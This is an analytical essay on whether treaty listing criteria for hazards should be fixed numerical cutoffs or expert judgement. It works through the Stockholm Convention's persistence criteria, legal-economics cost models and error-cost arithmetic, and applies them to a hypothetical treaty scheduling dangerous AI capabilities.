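# Rules versus standards in hazard listing criteria, and the case of AI capabilities

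## What are hazard listing criteria, and when is one a rule or a standard?

A hazard listing criterion is the test that a substance, technology or capability must meet before governments add it to a treaty's list of controlled things. Treaties tend to use lists when there are many hazards and new ones keep appearing. The main text sets out what governments must do about anything on the list, and the list sits in an annex that governments can extend without renegotiating the rest. The test for adding an entry therefore matters a great deal. Drafters can write it as a fixed number, so that anyone with the right measurement can tell whether something qualifies, or they can ask experts to look at all the evidence and judge whether the hazard is bad enough. Lawyers and economists call the first kind of test a rule and the second a standard, and anyone drafting a treaty on dangerous AI capabilities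 would face the same choice.

Chemicals offer the best-documented example. The Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants controls chemicals that break down slowly, build up in living things and travel far from their source. Governments adopted it in May 2001, and it entered into force three years later. It had 186 parties by September 2024, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23–27 September 2024* (2024), which covers one of the convention's expert meetings. Its list began with twelve pollutants, including DDT, PCBs and dioxins. The list has three parts: Annex A for chemicals that governments must eliminate, Annex B for those they must restrict, and Annex C for unwanted by-products.

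### How a chemical gets onto the list

Article 8 of the *Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants (POPs)* (Secretariat of the Stockholm Convention, 2020) sets out the route to listing a chemical. A party, usually a member state, sends a proposal to the secretariat, which checks only that it contains the required information. The proposal then goes to the review committee, whose members are experts in chemical assessment or management. Governments nominate them, and the conference of the parties appoints them with regard to geographical balance. The committee screens the chemical against the criteria in Annex D and sets the proposal aside if the chemical fails. The party may resubmit the proposal. If the committee sets it aside again, the party may take the matter to the conference, which can overrule the committee and let the proposal proceed.

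A chemical that passes the screening gets a longer study, called the risk profile, which the committee uses to decide whether the chemical's long-range transport is likely to cause significant harm to health or the environment, enough to warrant global action. The committee cannot stop the process just because full scientific certainty is lacking. If it decides that global action is warranted, it compares possible control measures and makes a recommendation. The conference makes the final decision, and Article 8 requires it to do so "in a precautionary manner".

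Adding a chemical to the list is easier than changing the criteria for listing. The committee and the conference must both try for consensus on a new chemical, but if that fails, two thirds of the committee members present and voting can adopt a recommendation, and three quarters of the parties present and voting can add the chemical. A party that cannot accept a new entry has a year to opt out, and any party may declare on joining that no new entry binds it until it ratifies that entry separately. Changing the criteria in Annex D requires consensus, with no fallback vote. One government cannot keep a new chemical off the list by itself, but it can block a new half-life figure, so the numbers the drafters wrote into the criteria are likely to stay there for a long time.

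Under this procedure, the conference added chlorpyrifos, medium-chain chlorinated paraffins and long-chain perfluorocarboxylic acids to Annex A at its meeting in Geneva in spring 2025, as recorded in the United Nations' official notice to the parties, *Amendments to Annex A* (2025). Chlorpyrifos is a pesticide. The other two entries cover groups of industrial chemicals, which the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025) describes as complex. All three entries include exemptions for particular uses.

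### What Annex D contains

Annex D, the Stockholm Convention's *Information Requirements and Screening Criteria*, has four tests. Most of them pair a number with something looser.

| Test | Numerical cutoff | Open-ended alternative or addition |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Half-life above two months in water, or six months in soil, or six months in sediment | Evidence that the chemical is "otherwise sufficiently persistent" |
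| Bioaccumulation | Bioconcentration or bioaccumulation factor above 5,000 in aquatic species; without such data, log Kow above 5 | Other reasons for concern, such as high toxicity or build-up in other species; telling levels in wild plants and animals |
| Long-range transport | Half-life in air above two days, for chemicals that travel mainly by air | Worrying levels far from any source; monitoring data; properties or models that show a potential to travel |
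| Adverse effects | None | Evidence of harm that justifies considering the chemical, or toxicity data that point to possible damage |

A half-life is the time it takes for half of a chemical to break down, so a quarter of a chemical with a half-life of six months remains after a year. A bioconcentration factor is the concentration of a chemical in an aquatic organism divided by its concentration in the surrounding water. Log Kow is a laboratory substitute for the bioconcentration factor. It compares a chemical's concentration in an oily alcohol with its concentration in water, on a logarithmic scale where 5 means the concentration in the alcohol is 100,000 times as high.

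Persistence is the running example because its two limbs differ so much. Limb (i) consists of the three half-lives. Limb (ii) accepts a chemical that is "otherwise sufficiently persistent" to justify considering it under the treaty, without specifying a figure, an environmental medium or a list of factors.

McLachlan (2018), in *Can the Stockholm convention address the spectrum of chemicals*, explains that regulators test for persistence because they nearly always have to act before they fully know a chemical's effects. If a chemical turns out to be harmful, they can stop emissions, and exposure soon fades if the chemical degrades quickly but continues if it doesn't. Half-life is therefore a measurable proxy for harm that cannot be undone, even though a chemical can last for centuries without hurting anyone.

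Applying limb (i) requires a measurement and a comparison. McLachlan reports that D4, an ingredient used to make silicones, has a half-life in sediment of between 242 and 365 days. Every value in that range exceeds six months (about 183 days), so D4 meets the persistence test despite the uncertainty in the measurement. Its half-life in water is only about four days, but the text joins the three media with "or", so meeting the threshold in sediment is enough. Limb (i) gives a committee member who finds this odd no grounds to object.

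A chemical with a half-life of fifty days in water that also falls short in soil and sediment fails limb (i). Under limb (ii), the committee judges from the chemical's dossier whether fifty days is nevertheless "sufficient", and two committees could reach different answers without either misreading the text.

The bioaccumulation test has an open clause of the same kind, which allowed PFOS, a fluorinated chemical, to be listed even though its bioconcentration factor in fish is below 5,000. The committee conceded this in its risk profile but, as McLachlan recounts, argued instead from the way PFOS concentrations rise up the food chain in air-breathing predators and from the high levels in animals in remote regions.

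Article 8 requires the committee to apply all of the screening criteria "in a flexible and transparent way" and to take the information into account in a balanced manner. This calls for judgement even with the half-life figures, though a committee would still find it hard to conclude that a half-life of eight months in soil does not exceed the six-month threshold.

### Defining a rule and a standard

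*Rules versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) offers the definition that best fits this contrast, based on when the law's content is decided. Lawmakers settle the content of a rule in advance, so only the facts remain to be found when a case comes up. A standard gets its content when somebody applies it to a case. Kaplow builds a theory of costs on this difference, since somebody must decide what the law requires, early or late. Limb (i) is a rule because negotiators decided before 2001 what half-life is too long, leaving the committee to look up half-lives. Limb (ii) is a standard because they left the committee to decide how long is too long.

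The definition needs a small adjustment to fit a treaty, because Kaplow has in mind individuals who act and then come before an adjudicator. For a listing criterion, the "case" is a nominated chemical, and nobody is accused of anything. A producer who misjudges how the committee will read "sufficiently persistent" is not penalized for making the chemical before it was listed, but loses a factory or product line built on that wrong guess.

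A law can be simple or detailed whether it is a rule or a standard. In *General Characteristics of Rules*, Kaplow (2012) separates how finely a law distinguishes between kinds of behaviour from when someone supplies those distinctions. Limb (i) is a very simple rule with three numbers. Negotiators could have set different half-lives for cold and warm water, or for sandy and peaty soil, and it would still have been a rule, because they would have fixed all of them beforehand. A standard can also be simple, like limb (ii), or it can name a dozen factors for the committee to consider and leave their weights open.

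People often confuse these two properties. They complain that a rule is crude when they really object to its simplicity, which a more detailed rule might fix. A committee with discretion would be just as crude if it relied on a rough habit of thought.

Not everyone accepts the timing definition. *Rules, Standards, and Such* (2020), a law review article that tries to classify all forms of decisional law, reports that people usually draw the line between vague and non-vague commands, but don't agree on what dimension separates the two or where along it the line falls. The article holds that the pair of terms works best as an evocative image. Kaplow's definition is a choice about how to use the terms rather than a discovered truth about law, and its merit is that one can usually check when a criterion's content became fixed.

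The two ways of distinguishing rules from standards mostly agree on Annex D, since its vague clauses are also the ones whose content is settled only after a chemical is nominated. They would disagree if the committee made it known that it never accepts a half-life in water below forty days under limb (ii). The wording would still be vague, but this part of its content would be settled before the next nomination, so that part of limb (ii) would be a rule under Kaplow's definition.

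### Three ways to retire a pilot

In *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983), Colin Diver, then a law professor at Boston University, challenged the idea that a well-drafted criterion is simply a "precise" one. His example is a 1959 American regulation that barred anyone over sixty from piloting a commercial airliner. He imagines a regulator who sensibly wants a pilot to stop flying when the expected cost of the accidents he might cause exceeds the cost of finding and training a replacement. The regulator considers three wordings.

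- No one may fly after his sixtieth birthday.
- No one may fly if he poses an unreasonable risk of an accident.
- No one may fly if he falls into one of the disqualifying categories in a set of tables, which combine age, experience, hours in the air, blood pressure, eyesight and much else.

Diver calls the age limit, the tables and "unreasonable risk" all rules, because he uses the word for any formula in which an agency expresses its policy. In Kaplow's terms, the age limit and the tables are rules, and "unreasonable risk" is a standard.

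He judges the wordings on three qualities. A wording is *transparent* if its words have a well-defined meaning that everyone in the relevant community accepts. It is *accessible* if people can apply it to concrete situations without much difficulty or effort. It is *congruent* if it produces the results the policymaker wanted.

The age limit is unambiguous and easy to apply, but it grounds many pilots who should be flying and may let some fly who should not. "Unreasonable risk" matches the regulator's aim almost word for word, but different officials will interpret it in widely different ways. It is also harder to apply than it looks, because deciding what is reasonable may require as many inquiries as the tables contain. The tables are objective and may well separate safe pilots from dangerous ones, but they are laborious to use.

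Adding exceptions or factors does not solve the problem. If the regulator keeps the age limit but exempts unusually fit sixty-year-olds, somebody must define "fit". "Reasonably healthy" is opaque, a weightlifting and running test has little to do with flying, and a full medical schedule brings back the tables. The regulator could instead start with "unreasonable risk" and add a list of factors such as age, alertness and experience. Diver thinks such lists add little if nobody specifies what the factors mean or how much each one counts.

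Diver also distrusts judgements based on wording alone. If everyone in aviation understood "unreasonable risk" to mean "older than sixty", the standard would be as transparent as the age limit. To find out how people understand a criterion, one would have to give a sample of its audience the same hypothetical cases and measure how often they agree with each other (transparency), how often they agree with the answers the policymaker wanted (congruence), and how long they take (accessibility). Diver regards these measures as expensive proxies, and he is right that nobody drafts regulations this way. But the experiment would be quite feasible for a review committee of a few dozen experts, and the same dossiers could go to several panels.

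Annex D fits the scheme well. Its half-life cutoffs are rules, like the age limit, and "otherwise sufficiently persistent" is a standard, like "unreasonable risk". The annex has no equivalent of the tables, though a computer model of a chemical's environmental fate would come close if the treaty fixed both the model and its cutoff in advance.

### One text for the committee, another for producers

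Diver's qualities all depend on who has to use the text, and a listing treaty has two sets of users. The committee uses Annex D, while a pesticide manufacturer uses the finished list. The entry for aldrin, for example, has a registry number that identifies the molecule and the word "None" beside production. The treaty binds governments, which must then prohibit production under their own law, but the company can still tell from the entry whether production is allowed. It doesn't need to know a half-life or decide what counts as sufficient. The entry is therefore a rule, whether the criterion used to list the chemical was a rule or a standard.

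In *Decision Rules and Conduct Rules*, Dan-Cohen (1984) takes up a distinction he traces to Jeremy Bentham, between laws that guide the public's behaviour and laws that direct the officials who apply those laws. He imagines a world in which each group hears only the laws meant for it, and calls this "acoustic separation".

Diver observes that agencies write vaguer criteria for granting licences than for prohibiting conduct, and explains that licensing criteria are addressed more to officials than to the regulated public. Officials share training and work under supervision, so they gain less from bright-line wording than the public does. A listing criterion resembles a licensing criterion in this respect, which counts in favour of a standard. The comparison is imperfect because agency staff answer to one employer, whereas the members of a treaty's review committee come from governments whose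 industries may make the chemical under review.

The separation is also incomplete in practice. Annex D is public, so a firm choosing between two molecules can check both against it. Under Article 3, parties that already assess new pesticides and industrial chemicals must also regulate with the aim of keeping new persistent pollutants off the market, taking the Annex D criteria into consideration. The criteria therefore reach producers through national regulators before any nomination. For that purpose, a half-life figure is more useful to a chemist than the word "sufficiently".

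Some list entries are more complicated than aldrin's. The entry for PFOA, another fluorinated chemical, covers its salts and any substance that degrades to it, and excludes five families of compounds. Applying the entry takes training in chemistry, but it is still a rule because its content was fixed before the ban took effect.

### What the AI equivalent would be

An equivalent treaty for AI would have a schedule of capabilities instead of a list of chemicals. The main text would set out what governments must do about any system with a scheduled capability, which might be to license, secure or forbid it. A party would nominate a capability, such as the ability to guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon, or to break into protected computer networks without human help. A review committee would assess the nomination against a listing criterion, and a conference of the parties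 would decide whether to list the capability.

That criterion could copy the two parts of the persistence test. A numerical part might add a capability to the schedule once any system scores above a fixed mark on a named test. A second part might add a capability that is "otherwise sufficiently dangerous" to justify international control. Drafters could also list models instead of capabilities, covering every model whose training took more than, say, 10^26 arithmetic operations. Training compute would then be a proxy for a model's capabilities, much as a half-life is a proxy for irreversible harm.

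The analogy between chemicals and AI capabilities is weakest at the finished entry. A molecule has a structure and a registry number, so once the conference has chosen a chemical, naming it is nearly enough to give producers a rule. Because a capability has neither, an entry such as "able to break into protected networks" would be a standard for developers, its content settled only when an inspector examined a particular model, unless the entry also named the test and the pass mark. PFOA's long definition is therefore a closer precedent than aldrin's single line. A pesticide maker also knows which molecule a plant will produce before the plant opens, whereas an AI developer can know the compute budget before training starts but may learn only afterwards what the model can do.

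## When does settling a cutoff in advance cost less than judging case by case?

Working out how long a chemical can last before it becomes a danger costs money, whether negotiators do it before they sign a treaty or a committee does it when a chemical is nominated. Kaplow compares the costs of the two approaches at three stages: lawmakers make the law, people decide how to act under it, and an adjudicator applies it to what they did. A rule usually costs more at the first stage because lawmakers must do the research before they can write anything definite. A standard usually costs more at the later stages because people who want to know what the law requires must predict a decision that nobody has made yet, and the adjudicator must then make it.

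Kaplow uses hazardous substances as an example. A government that wants to keep them out of the water supply can publish a list of substances that nobody may release, or it can prohibit the release of "hazardous substances" in general and let an adjudicator decide, after a release, whether the substance was hazardous. Kaplow points out that to write the list, the government must first pay for studies of which substances are dangerous and at what level. The general prohibition postpones that expense, but every firm with waste to dispose of may then need to do its own research, and the adjudicator may have to repeat that research in each dispute.

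### How often the same question comes up

Kaplow argues that a rule costs less than a standard when it will be applied often. The government pays to draw up a list once, but the list saves money every time a firm consults it or an adjudicator uses it to settle a dispute. He would therefore specify in advance how to dispose of dry-cleaning and automotive fluids, because many small businesses handle them and few could work out the effects on their own. For a substance that hardly anyone uses, a standard is better, because most of the situations a drafter might provide for will never arise and the research would be wasted.

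A rule suits common chemicals used in similar settings, while a standard suits rare chemicals used in varied ones. Similarity matters as much as the number of cases, because a drafter can't settle anything in advance if a thousand cases each raise a different question.

Isaac Ehrlich and Richard Posner made a cost argument of this kind eighteen years before Kaplow, in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (1974). Kaplow credits them and Diver with many of the points about how rules and standards affect legal costs and behaviour. He cites their article both on how precise a law should be and on when lawmakers should settle its content. Posner's *Regulation (Agencies) versus Litigation (Courts)* (2010) restated the argument in terms of fixed and marginal costs. Designing a rule has a high fixed cost, but if the rule is very clear and the penalties are stiff, people may comply without much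 enforcement, so each further case costs little. Rules are attractive when the alternative is a vague standard that people would often break, or arguably break, and each instance would lead to a proceeding.

The Stockholm Convention regulates chemicals by listing them, which already settles the choice between a rule and a standard in Kaplow's illustration. The same choice arises again in the criterion for adding chemicals to the list, where the recurring question is whether a given chemical is persistent enough.

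### The inequality

Kaplow's model covers several situations. In the simplest one to apply to listing, people find out what the law requires before they act, whichever form it takes, and no decision serves as a precedent for later ones. A rule then costs more than a standard only if

k > nc + npe

Every cost in this expression is a difference between the rule and the standard. Negotiating the phrase "otherwise sufficiently persistent" also takes time, so k is only the extra cost of negotiating a half-life figure.

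| Symbol | In Kaplow's model | In a listing treaty |
|---|---|---|
| k | Extra cost of making the law as a rule | Extra cost of fixing the cutoff, including studies and negotiation |
| n | Number of people who look into the law before acting | Number of times producers assess their own products against the criterion |
| c | Extra cost to each of them of interpreting a standard | Extra cost of each self-assessment when the producer must predict the committee's judgement |
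| p | Chance that an act comes before an adjudicator | Chance that a product a producer has assessed comes before the committee, so that np is the number of reviews |
| e | Extra cost of deciding each case under a standard | Extra cost of each committee review when there is no cutoff to apply |

The left side is what the parties spend to have a cutoff, and the right side is what producers and the committee save by having one.

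Suppose, using invented figures, that fixing a cutoff costs an extra $20 million, and that producers will make 2,000 self-assessments of industrial chemicals similar enough for one half-life figure to serve them all. Without a cutoff, producers must predict the committee's judgement instead of comparing a half-life with a number, which adds $20,000 to each assessment, or $40 million in total. Ten of the chemicals reach the committee, and each review costs an extra $1 million without a cutoff, or $10 million in total. The cutoff therefore avoids $50 million in costs, for a net saving of $30 million.

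In a second illustrative case, suppose five AI developers each have a model with an unusual new capability that governments might add to a schedule. Setting a cutoff would again cost an extra $20 million. Without one, each developer spends an extra $500,000 trying to predict what a committee will decide, or $2.5 million in all, and three of the capabilities go to review at an extra $1 million each. The standard's extra costs total only $5.5 million, making it $14.5 million cheaper than the cutoff. Each self-assessment costs twenty-five times as much as in the chemical case, but there are too few cases to repay the research needed to set a cutoff.

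Four fifths of the savings in the chemical case go to producers. A committee that looked only at its own budget would count $10 million in savings against $20 million in costs and prefer the standard. Kaplow, citing Diver, says that regulators may care more about their own costs of making and applying law than about the costs to private parties. He also warns against measuring frequency by counting formal decisions, because a rule may lead many people to comply cheaply without any dispute, and a long docket may consist of one-off situations that no drafter could have anticipated.

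Variety among the chemicals raises k. If the 2,000 chemicals fell into ten families, each needing its own study and half-life cutoff, setting the cutoffs would cost $200 million, and judging case by case would be much cheaper. Negotiators could avoid that expense by using one cutoff for all ten families, but they would then misclassify some chemicals.

The size of k is also partly a choice. Kaplow argues that drafters should take more care over a law the more often people engage in the behaviour it governs. Negotiators in the chemical case could double their spending to $40 million to find a better cutoff, and the rule would still be cheaper than judging case by case. Spending that much on a cutoff for five developers would make little sense.

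### Listing looks forward

Kaplow mainly analyzes law that penalizes people for what they have already done. He notes that the analysis changes for licences and other decisions about future conduct, because these decisions are made before the conduct they govern. It may then hardly matter whether the law is settled early or late.

Listing is a decision of this kind. The treaty does not penalize producers for what they made before a listing, so only those about to commit money that a listing would waste have a reason to predict the committee's view. The term nc covers only them.

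If no producer plans ahead in this way, nc drops out. Eric Posner's *Standards, Rules, and Social Norms* (1997) starts its restatement of the model with this case, in which nobody looks into the law under either form and the legislature weighs the cost of making a rule against the cost of the cases it expects. In the chemical example, the rule then costs $20 million and the standard $10 million, so the standard is the better choice. The rule still spares the committee from arguing the same point ten times, but the savings over ten reviews don't cover the cost of making it.

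The true figure for chemicals probably lies between these extremes. Some producers consult Annex D early because of its role in national approval. Under an AI treaty, the savings from self-assessment could be a strong reason to set a cutoff in advance only if the treaty had a similar link to national approval or developers had expensive plans to protect.

Richard Posner argues that when an activity could cause a catastrophe, governments should control it in advance instead of relying on punishment afterwards, because deterrence sometimes fails and whoever caused the disaster may be unable to pay for it. But he describes advance control and rules as only loosely associated. A committee that uses its judgement to list a capability before anyone misuses it is also acting in advance. Posner's argument is therefore a reason to have a listing treaty, but not a reason to choose a cutoff over case-by-case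 judgement, even for severe hazards.

### Paying for the cutoff more than once

The inequality counts k only once. If knowledge or technology changes and the parties have to set the cutoff again, they incur that cost again. If they set it m times over the period, at the same cost each time, the rule costs more when mk exceeds nc + npe.

Suppose the $50 million of savings in the chemical case is spread evenly over ten years, at $5 million a year. A cutoff that costs $20 million to set must then last four years to pay for itself. Setting it twice in the decade costs $40 million, so the rule is still cheaper, but setting it every two years costs $100 million, which makes the standard cheaper by $50 million. How fast a cutoff goes out of date therefore matters as much as how many cases it covers, which is a particular worry for AI.

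Revising a cutoff may cost less than setting the original, since the parties can reuse studies and may only have to change a number. If each revision cost $4 million, the original cutoff and four revisions over ten years would cost $36 million in total, and the rule would again cost less than judging case by case. Under the Stockholm Convention, though, any change to Annex D requires consensus, so negotiating a revision could cost as much as negotiating the original.

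Kaplow accepts that the prospect of change makes a rule less valuable, but he thinks the guidance it gives in the meantime is still useful. Lawmakers write tax codes in great detail, for example, even though they revise them often. In his view, changes to standards also burden people, because an adjudicator can change how a standard applies without announcing it. People who must predict the outcome then have to guess whether a change is coming, which raises c in the inequality. He also doubts that fields governed heavily by rules, such as tax and environmental regulation, change more slowly than the way courts apply negligence law.

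This defence works better for a national agency than for a treaty. An agency can often amend its own regulation, but a treaty's parties may leave an outdated figure in place because one of them objects. The parties then avoid incurring k again, but producers and the committee keep applying a number that few people would now choose.

### How precedent turns a standard into a rule

The inequality also leaves out precedent. Once a committee has announced how it reads "sufficiently persistent", the next producer with a similar chemical can look up the answer. Kaplow says that precedent converts a standard into a rule, perhaps only partially, and he extends the point to less authoritative statements, such as an agency's public account of how it reads the law. A committee's published reasoning could guide producers even if it did not bind later members, as long as those members followed it.

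Kaplow is sceptical of starting with a standard and letting rules grow out of it through precedent. Whoever sets the precedent still bears most of the cost of formulating a rule, and until then everyone goes without the rule's benefits. The main reason to wait is that more information may turn up, but tribunals often set precedents knowing little more than people knew at the start, and a single case provides only one data point. A study commissioned at the outset may yield more information than years of waiting for the right case.

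The chemical example illustrates the cost of waiting to set a cutoff. Suppose producers make 200 of their 2,000 self-assessments before the committee's first decision. They spend an extra $4 million on prediction, and the first review costs an extra $1 million. If the committee then spends $20 million on the research needed to announce a general cutoff, the total is $25 million. That is half the cost of a standard without precedent, but $5 million more than fixing the cutoff at the beginning.

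Precedent becomes much cheaper, at $5 million in total, if the committee skips the research and takes a general figure from the dossier in front of it. But the remaining 1,800 self-assessments then depend on a number drawn from one chemical. This may be acceptable if the committee keeps testing the number against later cases, though each test reduces the savings.

*A Theory of Rational Jurisprudence*, a 2010 paper by Scott Baker and Claudio Mezzetti, models this trade-off for courts. Its judges have limited resources and do not know the best legal rule, but they can learn about it by investigating cases. They investigate some cases fully and apply precedent mechanically to others. The resulting law mixes efficient and inefficient rules, and the degree of inefficiency varies with how burdensome cases are to decide relative to how harmful errors are. Even a perfectly rational court sometimes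 treats like cases differently. The model is about judges, but a review committee also has limited time, so it would have the same reason to leave a mediocre precedent alone when a new investigation would take a lot of work.

### Producers who can read a rule but cannot predict a standard

The analysis so far has assumed that producers look into the law whether it is a rule or a standard, or ignore it in both cases. Small producers may look into a rule but not a standard, because they can afford to compare a half-life with a published number but not to hire somebody who can predict how an expert committee will weigh a dossier.

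Suppose that checking a chemical against the cutoff costs $1,000, predicting the committee's judgement costs $21,000, and the answer is worth $10,000 to the producer because it may lead to a better choice of molecule. Prediction still costs $20,000 more than checking, but no sensible producer will pay $21,000 for an answer worth $10,000. The cutoff therefore no longer saves the $40 million on prediction, because nobody would have spent that money under the standard.

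Here, most of the rule's benefit comes from changes in what producers make. All 2,000 assessments go ahead under the rule, at a total cost of $2 million, and lead to better decisions worth $20 million. The rule also saves $10 million on reviews, which brings its benefits to $30 million. Fixing the cutoff costs another $20 million, so the rule costs $22 million in total and still has a net benefit of $8 million.

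These figures understate the benefit because they count only the information's value to the producer. A producer who switches to a molecule that breaks down quickly also spares other people the effects of the persistent one. Kaplow finds that private and social incentives to learn about the law match in the simplest case, where people are strictly liable for the harm they cause and adjudicators make no predictable errors. The Stockholm Convention does not impose that kind of liability on the maker of an unlisted chemical, so the maker will probably look into the criterion less than it should.

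A standard can be subtler than a rule and still change behaviour less. Kaplow argues that refinements in how an adjudicator applies a standard affect conduct only to the extent that people can predict them. A committee might carefully weigh temperature, soil type and breakdown products, but a chemist who can't predict its decision will choose the same molecule as if it had ignored those factors.

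In practice, some producers will predict how a standard will be applied, others will learn what the law requires only if a rule states it, and some will do neither. Eric Posner notes that the choice between a rule and a standard depends on the size of each group and on what each would gain. A large AI company might well pay for a forecast of the committee's decision that a university laboratory could not afford. But the laboratory affects the choice only if it might build something the treaty covers. Kaplow makes a similar point about detailed rules on routes for hazardous cargo, which most drivers lose little by ignoring because they never carry any.

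### Where the numbers would come from

Eric Posner doubts that a legislature could use the model. It would have to estimate the cost of making a rule, the cost of enforcing a standard, the price of legal advice, and the likelihood of harm both when people know the law and when they don't. He argues that hearings thorough enough to produce these estimates would also show what the law should say, so the legislature might as well enact a rule. Before holding narrower hearings, it would have to decide whether they were worth the expense, which would take more information, and so on without end. He also doubts that relying on prior knowledge would help much, since he sees no reason why lawmakers would know enough to choose the form of a law but not its content.

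This last step is less convincing for listing. Negotiators can find out roughly how many chemicals are in commercial use without knowing what half-life is too long, and a rough figure is enough. The rule would still be cheaper in the chemical case if the true amount were $25 million rather than $50 million, and the standard would still be cheaper in the AI case if the true amount were $16.5 million rather than $5.5 million. Posner agrees that economic models can usefully draw attention to variables that nobody can measure precisely, but he suspects that this defence fails for the choice between rules and standards.

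He also observes that legislatures don't behave as the model suggests, but mostly imitate earlier laws. This matters for treaty drafters because copying makes k very small. A drafter who copies a compute cutoff from a national law spends almost nothing on making the rule, and may choose a rule for that reason even if it will cover few cases. The drafter has then also skipped the research that k would normally include, so the number may fit the new treaty poorly.

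### The assumption of equal content

These calculations all assume that the rule and the standard draw the line in the same place. If negotiators would set the half-life cutoff at two months, the committee would also settle on two months, but later and after more argument. Kaplow makes this assumption to separate when a law's content is decided from how detailed the law is.

He thinks the assumption is fairer to standards than it looks because adjudicators may not consider every relevant fact, though people tend to imagine they do. In an ordinary negligence dispute with modest stakes, nobody commissions many expert studies. The adjudicator may rely on a few facts, and a detailed rule can be more refined than a decision based on so few. The argument is weaker for a treaty's review committee, which takes up few chemicals and studies each at length.

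Richard Posner explains when it becomes hard to keep a rule and a standard equal in content. A rule excludes facts that its drafters did not foresee or left out for simplicity, while someone applying a standard can use information that emerged after the drafting. Drafters can add exceptions, but Posner notes that these create disputes about where each exception ends, which adjudicators usually settle by asking what the rule was for. Applying the rule then becomes more like applying a standard, and e shrinks along with the savings that were supposed to justify the cutoff.

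When a rule and a standard can produce different lists, drafting and application costs are only part of the comparison. In the chemical case, the rule's $30 million advantage disappears if the cutoff misses a single chemical that the committee would have listed and that chemical causes more than $30 million of damage.

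## Do cutoffs misclassify more hazards than expert judgement does?

A half-life is only a proxy for harm, so a cutoff based on it will misclassify some chemicals. If negotiators used a half-life of six months in soil as their only test, they would list some harmless chemicals that last longer than that (over-inclusion) and leave out some harmful ones that break down sooner (under-inclusion). Moving the cutoff can't eliminate both errors as long as the half-lives of harmful and harmless chemicals overlap. Lowering it to four months would list more chemicals of both kinds, and raising it to eight months would list fewer of both.

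A half-life cutoff is also hard to apply because a chemical's half-life varies with conditions. Chlorpyrifos, a pesticide that governments listed under the Stockholm Convention in 2025, has a half-life in water of about 100 days at 15°C and about 10 days at 35°C, so whether it exceeds the convention's two-month cutoff depends on the water's temperature.

Experts can account for temperature and any other factor that a cutoff ignores. But they also make mistakes, and two experts with the same dossier may make different ones. Comparing experts with cutoffs requires weighing the errors as well as counting them, because a missed hazard and a wrongful listing rarely do equal harm.

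### How likely a hazard must be before listing makes sense

Let p be the probability that a substance is hazardous enough to belong on the list. If governments list it and it is harmless, producers and users have given up something useful for nothing, at a cost of F. If governments leave it off and it is hazardous, the cost is M, which is the damage that listing would have prevented minus the cost of the controls. The expected cost of error is (1 − p)F for listing and pM for not listing. Listing is the better choice when

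pM > (1 − p)F

which rearranges to

p > F/(F + M)

The error-cost ratio, M/F, is the harm from missing a hazard divided by the harm from a wrongful listing. If the two errors are equally harmful, governments should list a substance only when it is more likely than not to be hazardous. If missing a hazard is 20 times as harmful as a wrongful listing, the threshold falls to a 1/21 chance, or about 5%, that the substance is hazardous. A government that accepts this ratio should list many substances that it believes are probably harmless.

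The same formula applies to a committee and to a cutoff. A committee estimates p for the substance it is reviewing. Drafters have to estimate p for substances just above and just below a possible cutoff, and the cutoff is right when p at that point equals F/(F + M). If missing a hazard is much worse than listing a harmless substance, that is a reason to set a low cutoff or to tell the committee to list on weak evidence, but it doesn't by itself favour a cutoff or a committee.

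Committees have one advantage over cutoffs, because F and M differ between substances. Wrongly listing a chemical with no substitute does more harm than wrongly listing one of ten similar solvents. A committee can demand more evidence before listing the chemical with no substitute, while a single cutoff treats both alike. The formula assumes that governments must decide now. If a missing study would settle the matter in six months, waiting may be better than either listing the substance or leaving it unlisted.

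### Ten thousand substances

Suppose, with invented figures, that 10,000 substances are on the market and 100 of them are hazardous. Drafters can choose a loose cutoff, which flags 90% of the hazardous substances and 5% of the harmless ones, or a strict cutoff, which flags 60% and 0.5% respectively.

| | Loose cutoff | Strict cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous substances listed | 90 | 60 |
| Hazardous substances missed | 10 | 40 |
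| Harmless substances listed | 495 | about 50 |
| Share of the list that is hazardous | 15% | 55% |

The loose cutoff looks very bad in the last row. It flags only one harmless substance in twenty, but there are 99 times as many harmless substances as hazardous ones, so they still make up most of the list. Whether this matters depends on how much worse a miss (M) is than a wrongful listing (F). Compared with the strict cutoff, the loose one adds about 445 wrongful listings and avoids 30 misses, so it is better only if 30M is greater than 445F, meaning that a miss is more than about 15 times as bad as a wrongful listing.

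| Error-cost ratio (M/F) | Total cost of errors, loose cutoff | Total cost of errors, strict cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 505F | 90F |
| 10 | 595F | 450F |
| 15 | 645F | 650F |
| 20 | 695F | 850F |
| 50 | 995F | 2,050F |

This result agrees with the formula for p. Of the 475 substances between the two cutoffs, 30 are hazardous, so a substance in that range has about a 6.3% chance of being hazardous. At a ratio of 15, F/(F + M) is also about 6.3%. The 15% in the first table is the wrong figure for deciding whether to move the cutoff, because it includes the substances that both cutoffs would list.

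The break-even ratio depends on how common hazards are. If 1,000 of the 10,000 substances were hazardous and the two cutoffs kept the same percentages, the loose cutoff would be better at any ratio above about 1.4. If only ten were hazardous, the ratio would have to be above about 150. Nobody knows the true number for chemicals. Blepp, Groß and colleagues (2012), in *Development of a List of Potential POP Candidates for the Stockholm Convention*, written for the German environment agency, noted that governments had listed 22 chemicals while tens of thousands were on the market, and called how many more would follow a key question for the treaty. Their own search produced a group of twelve potential candidates.

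### What an expert review is worth

If experts reviewed all 585 substances that the loose cutoff flags without error, they would strike off the 495 harmless ones and keep the 90 hazardous ones. At a cost of c per review, this would cost 585c and save 495F, so it would be worthwhile if c were below about 0.85F. This threshold assumes that the loose cutoff is the best alternative to expert review. At an error-cost ratio of 10, drafters without experts would choose the strict cutoff instead, and each review would be worth at most 0.6F.

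Real experts make mistakes. If they remove 90% of the harmless substances from the list but also 10% of the hazardous ones, about 50 wrongful entries remain and missed hazards rise from 10 to 19. If a missed hazard costs 20 times as much as a wrongful listing (F), errors cost 430F instead of 695F, so reviews are worthwhile only if each costs less than about 0.45F. At the earlier invented figure of $1 million per review, a wrongful listing would have to cost more than $2.2 million for reviews to be worthwhile.

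At a ratio of 60, these reviews aren't worth having even if they are free. The experts save 445F by removing harmless substances but lose 540F by removing nine hazardous ones. Above the break-even ratio of about 50, governments would do better to keep everything the loose cutoff flags than to let experts of this quality remove entries.

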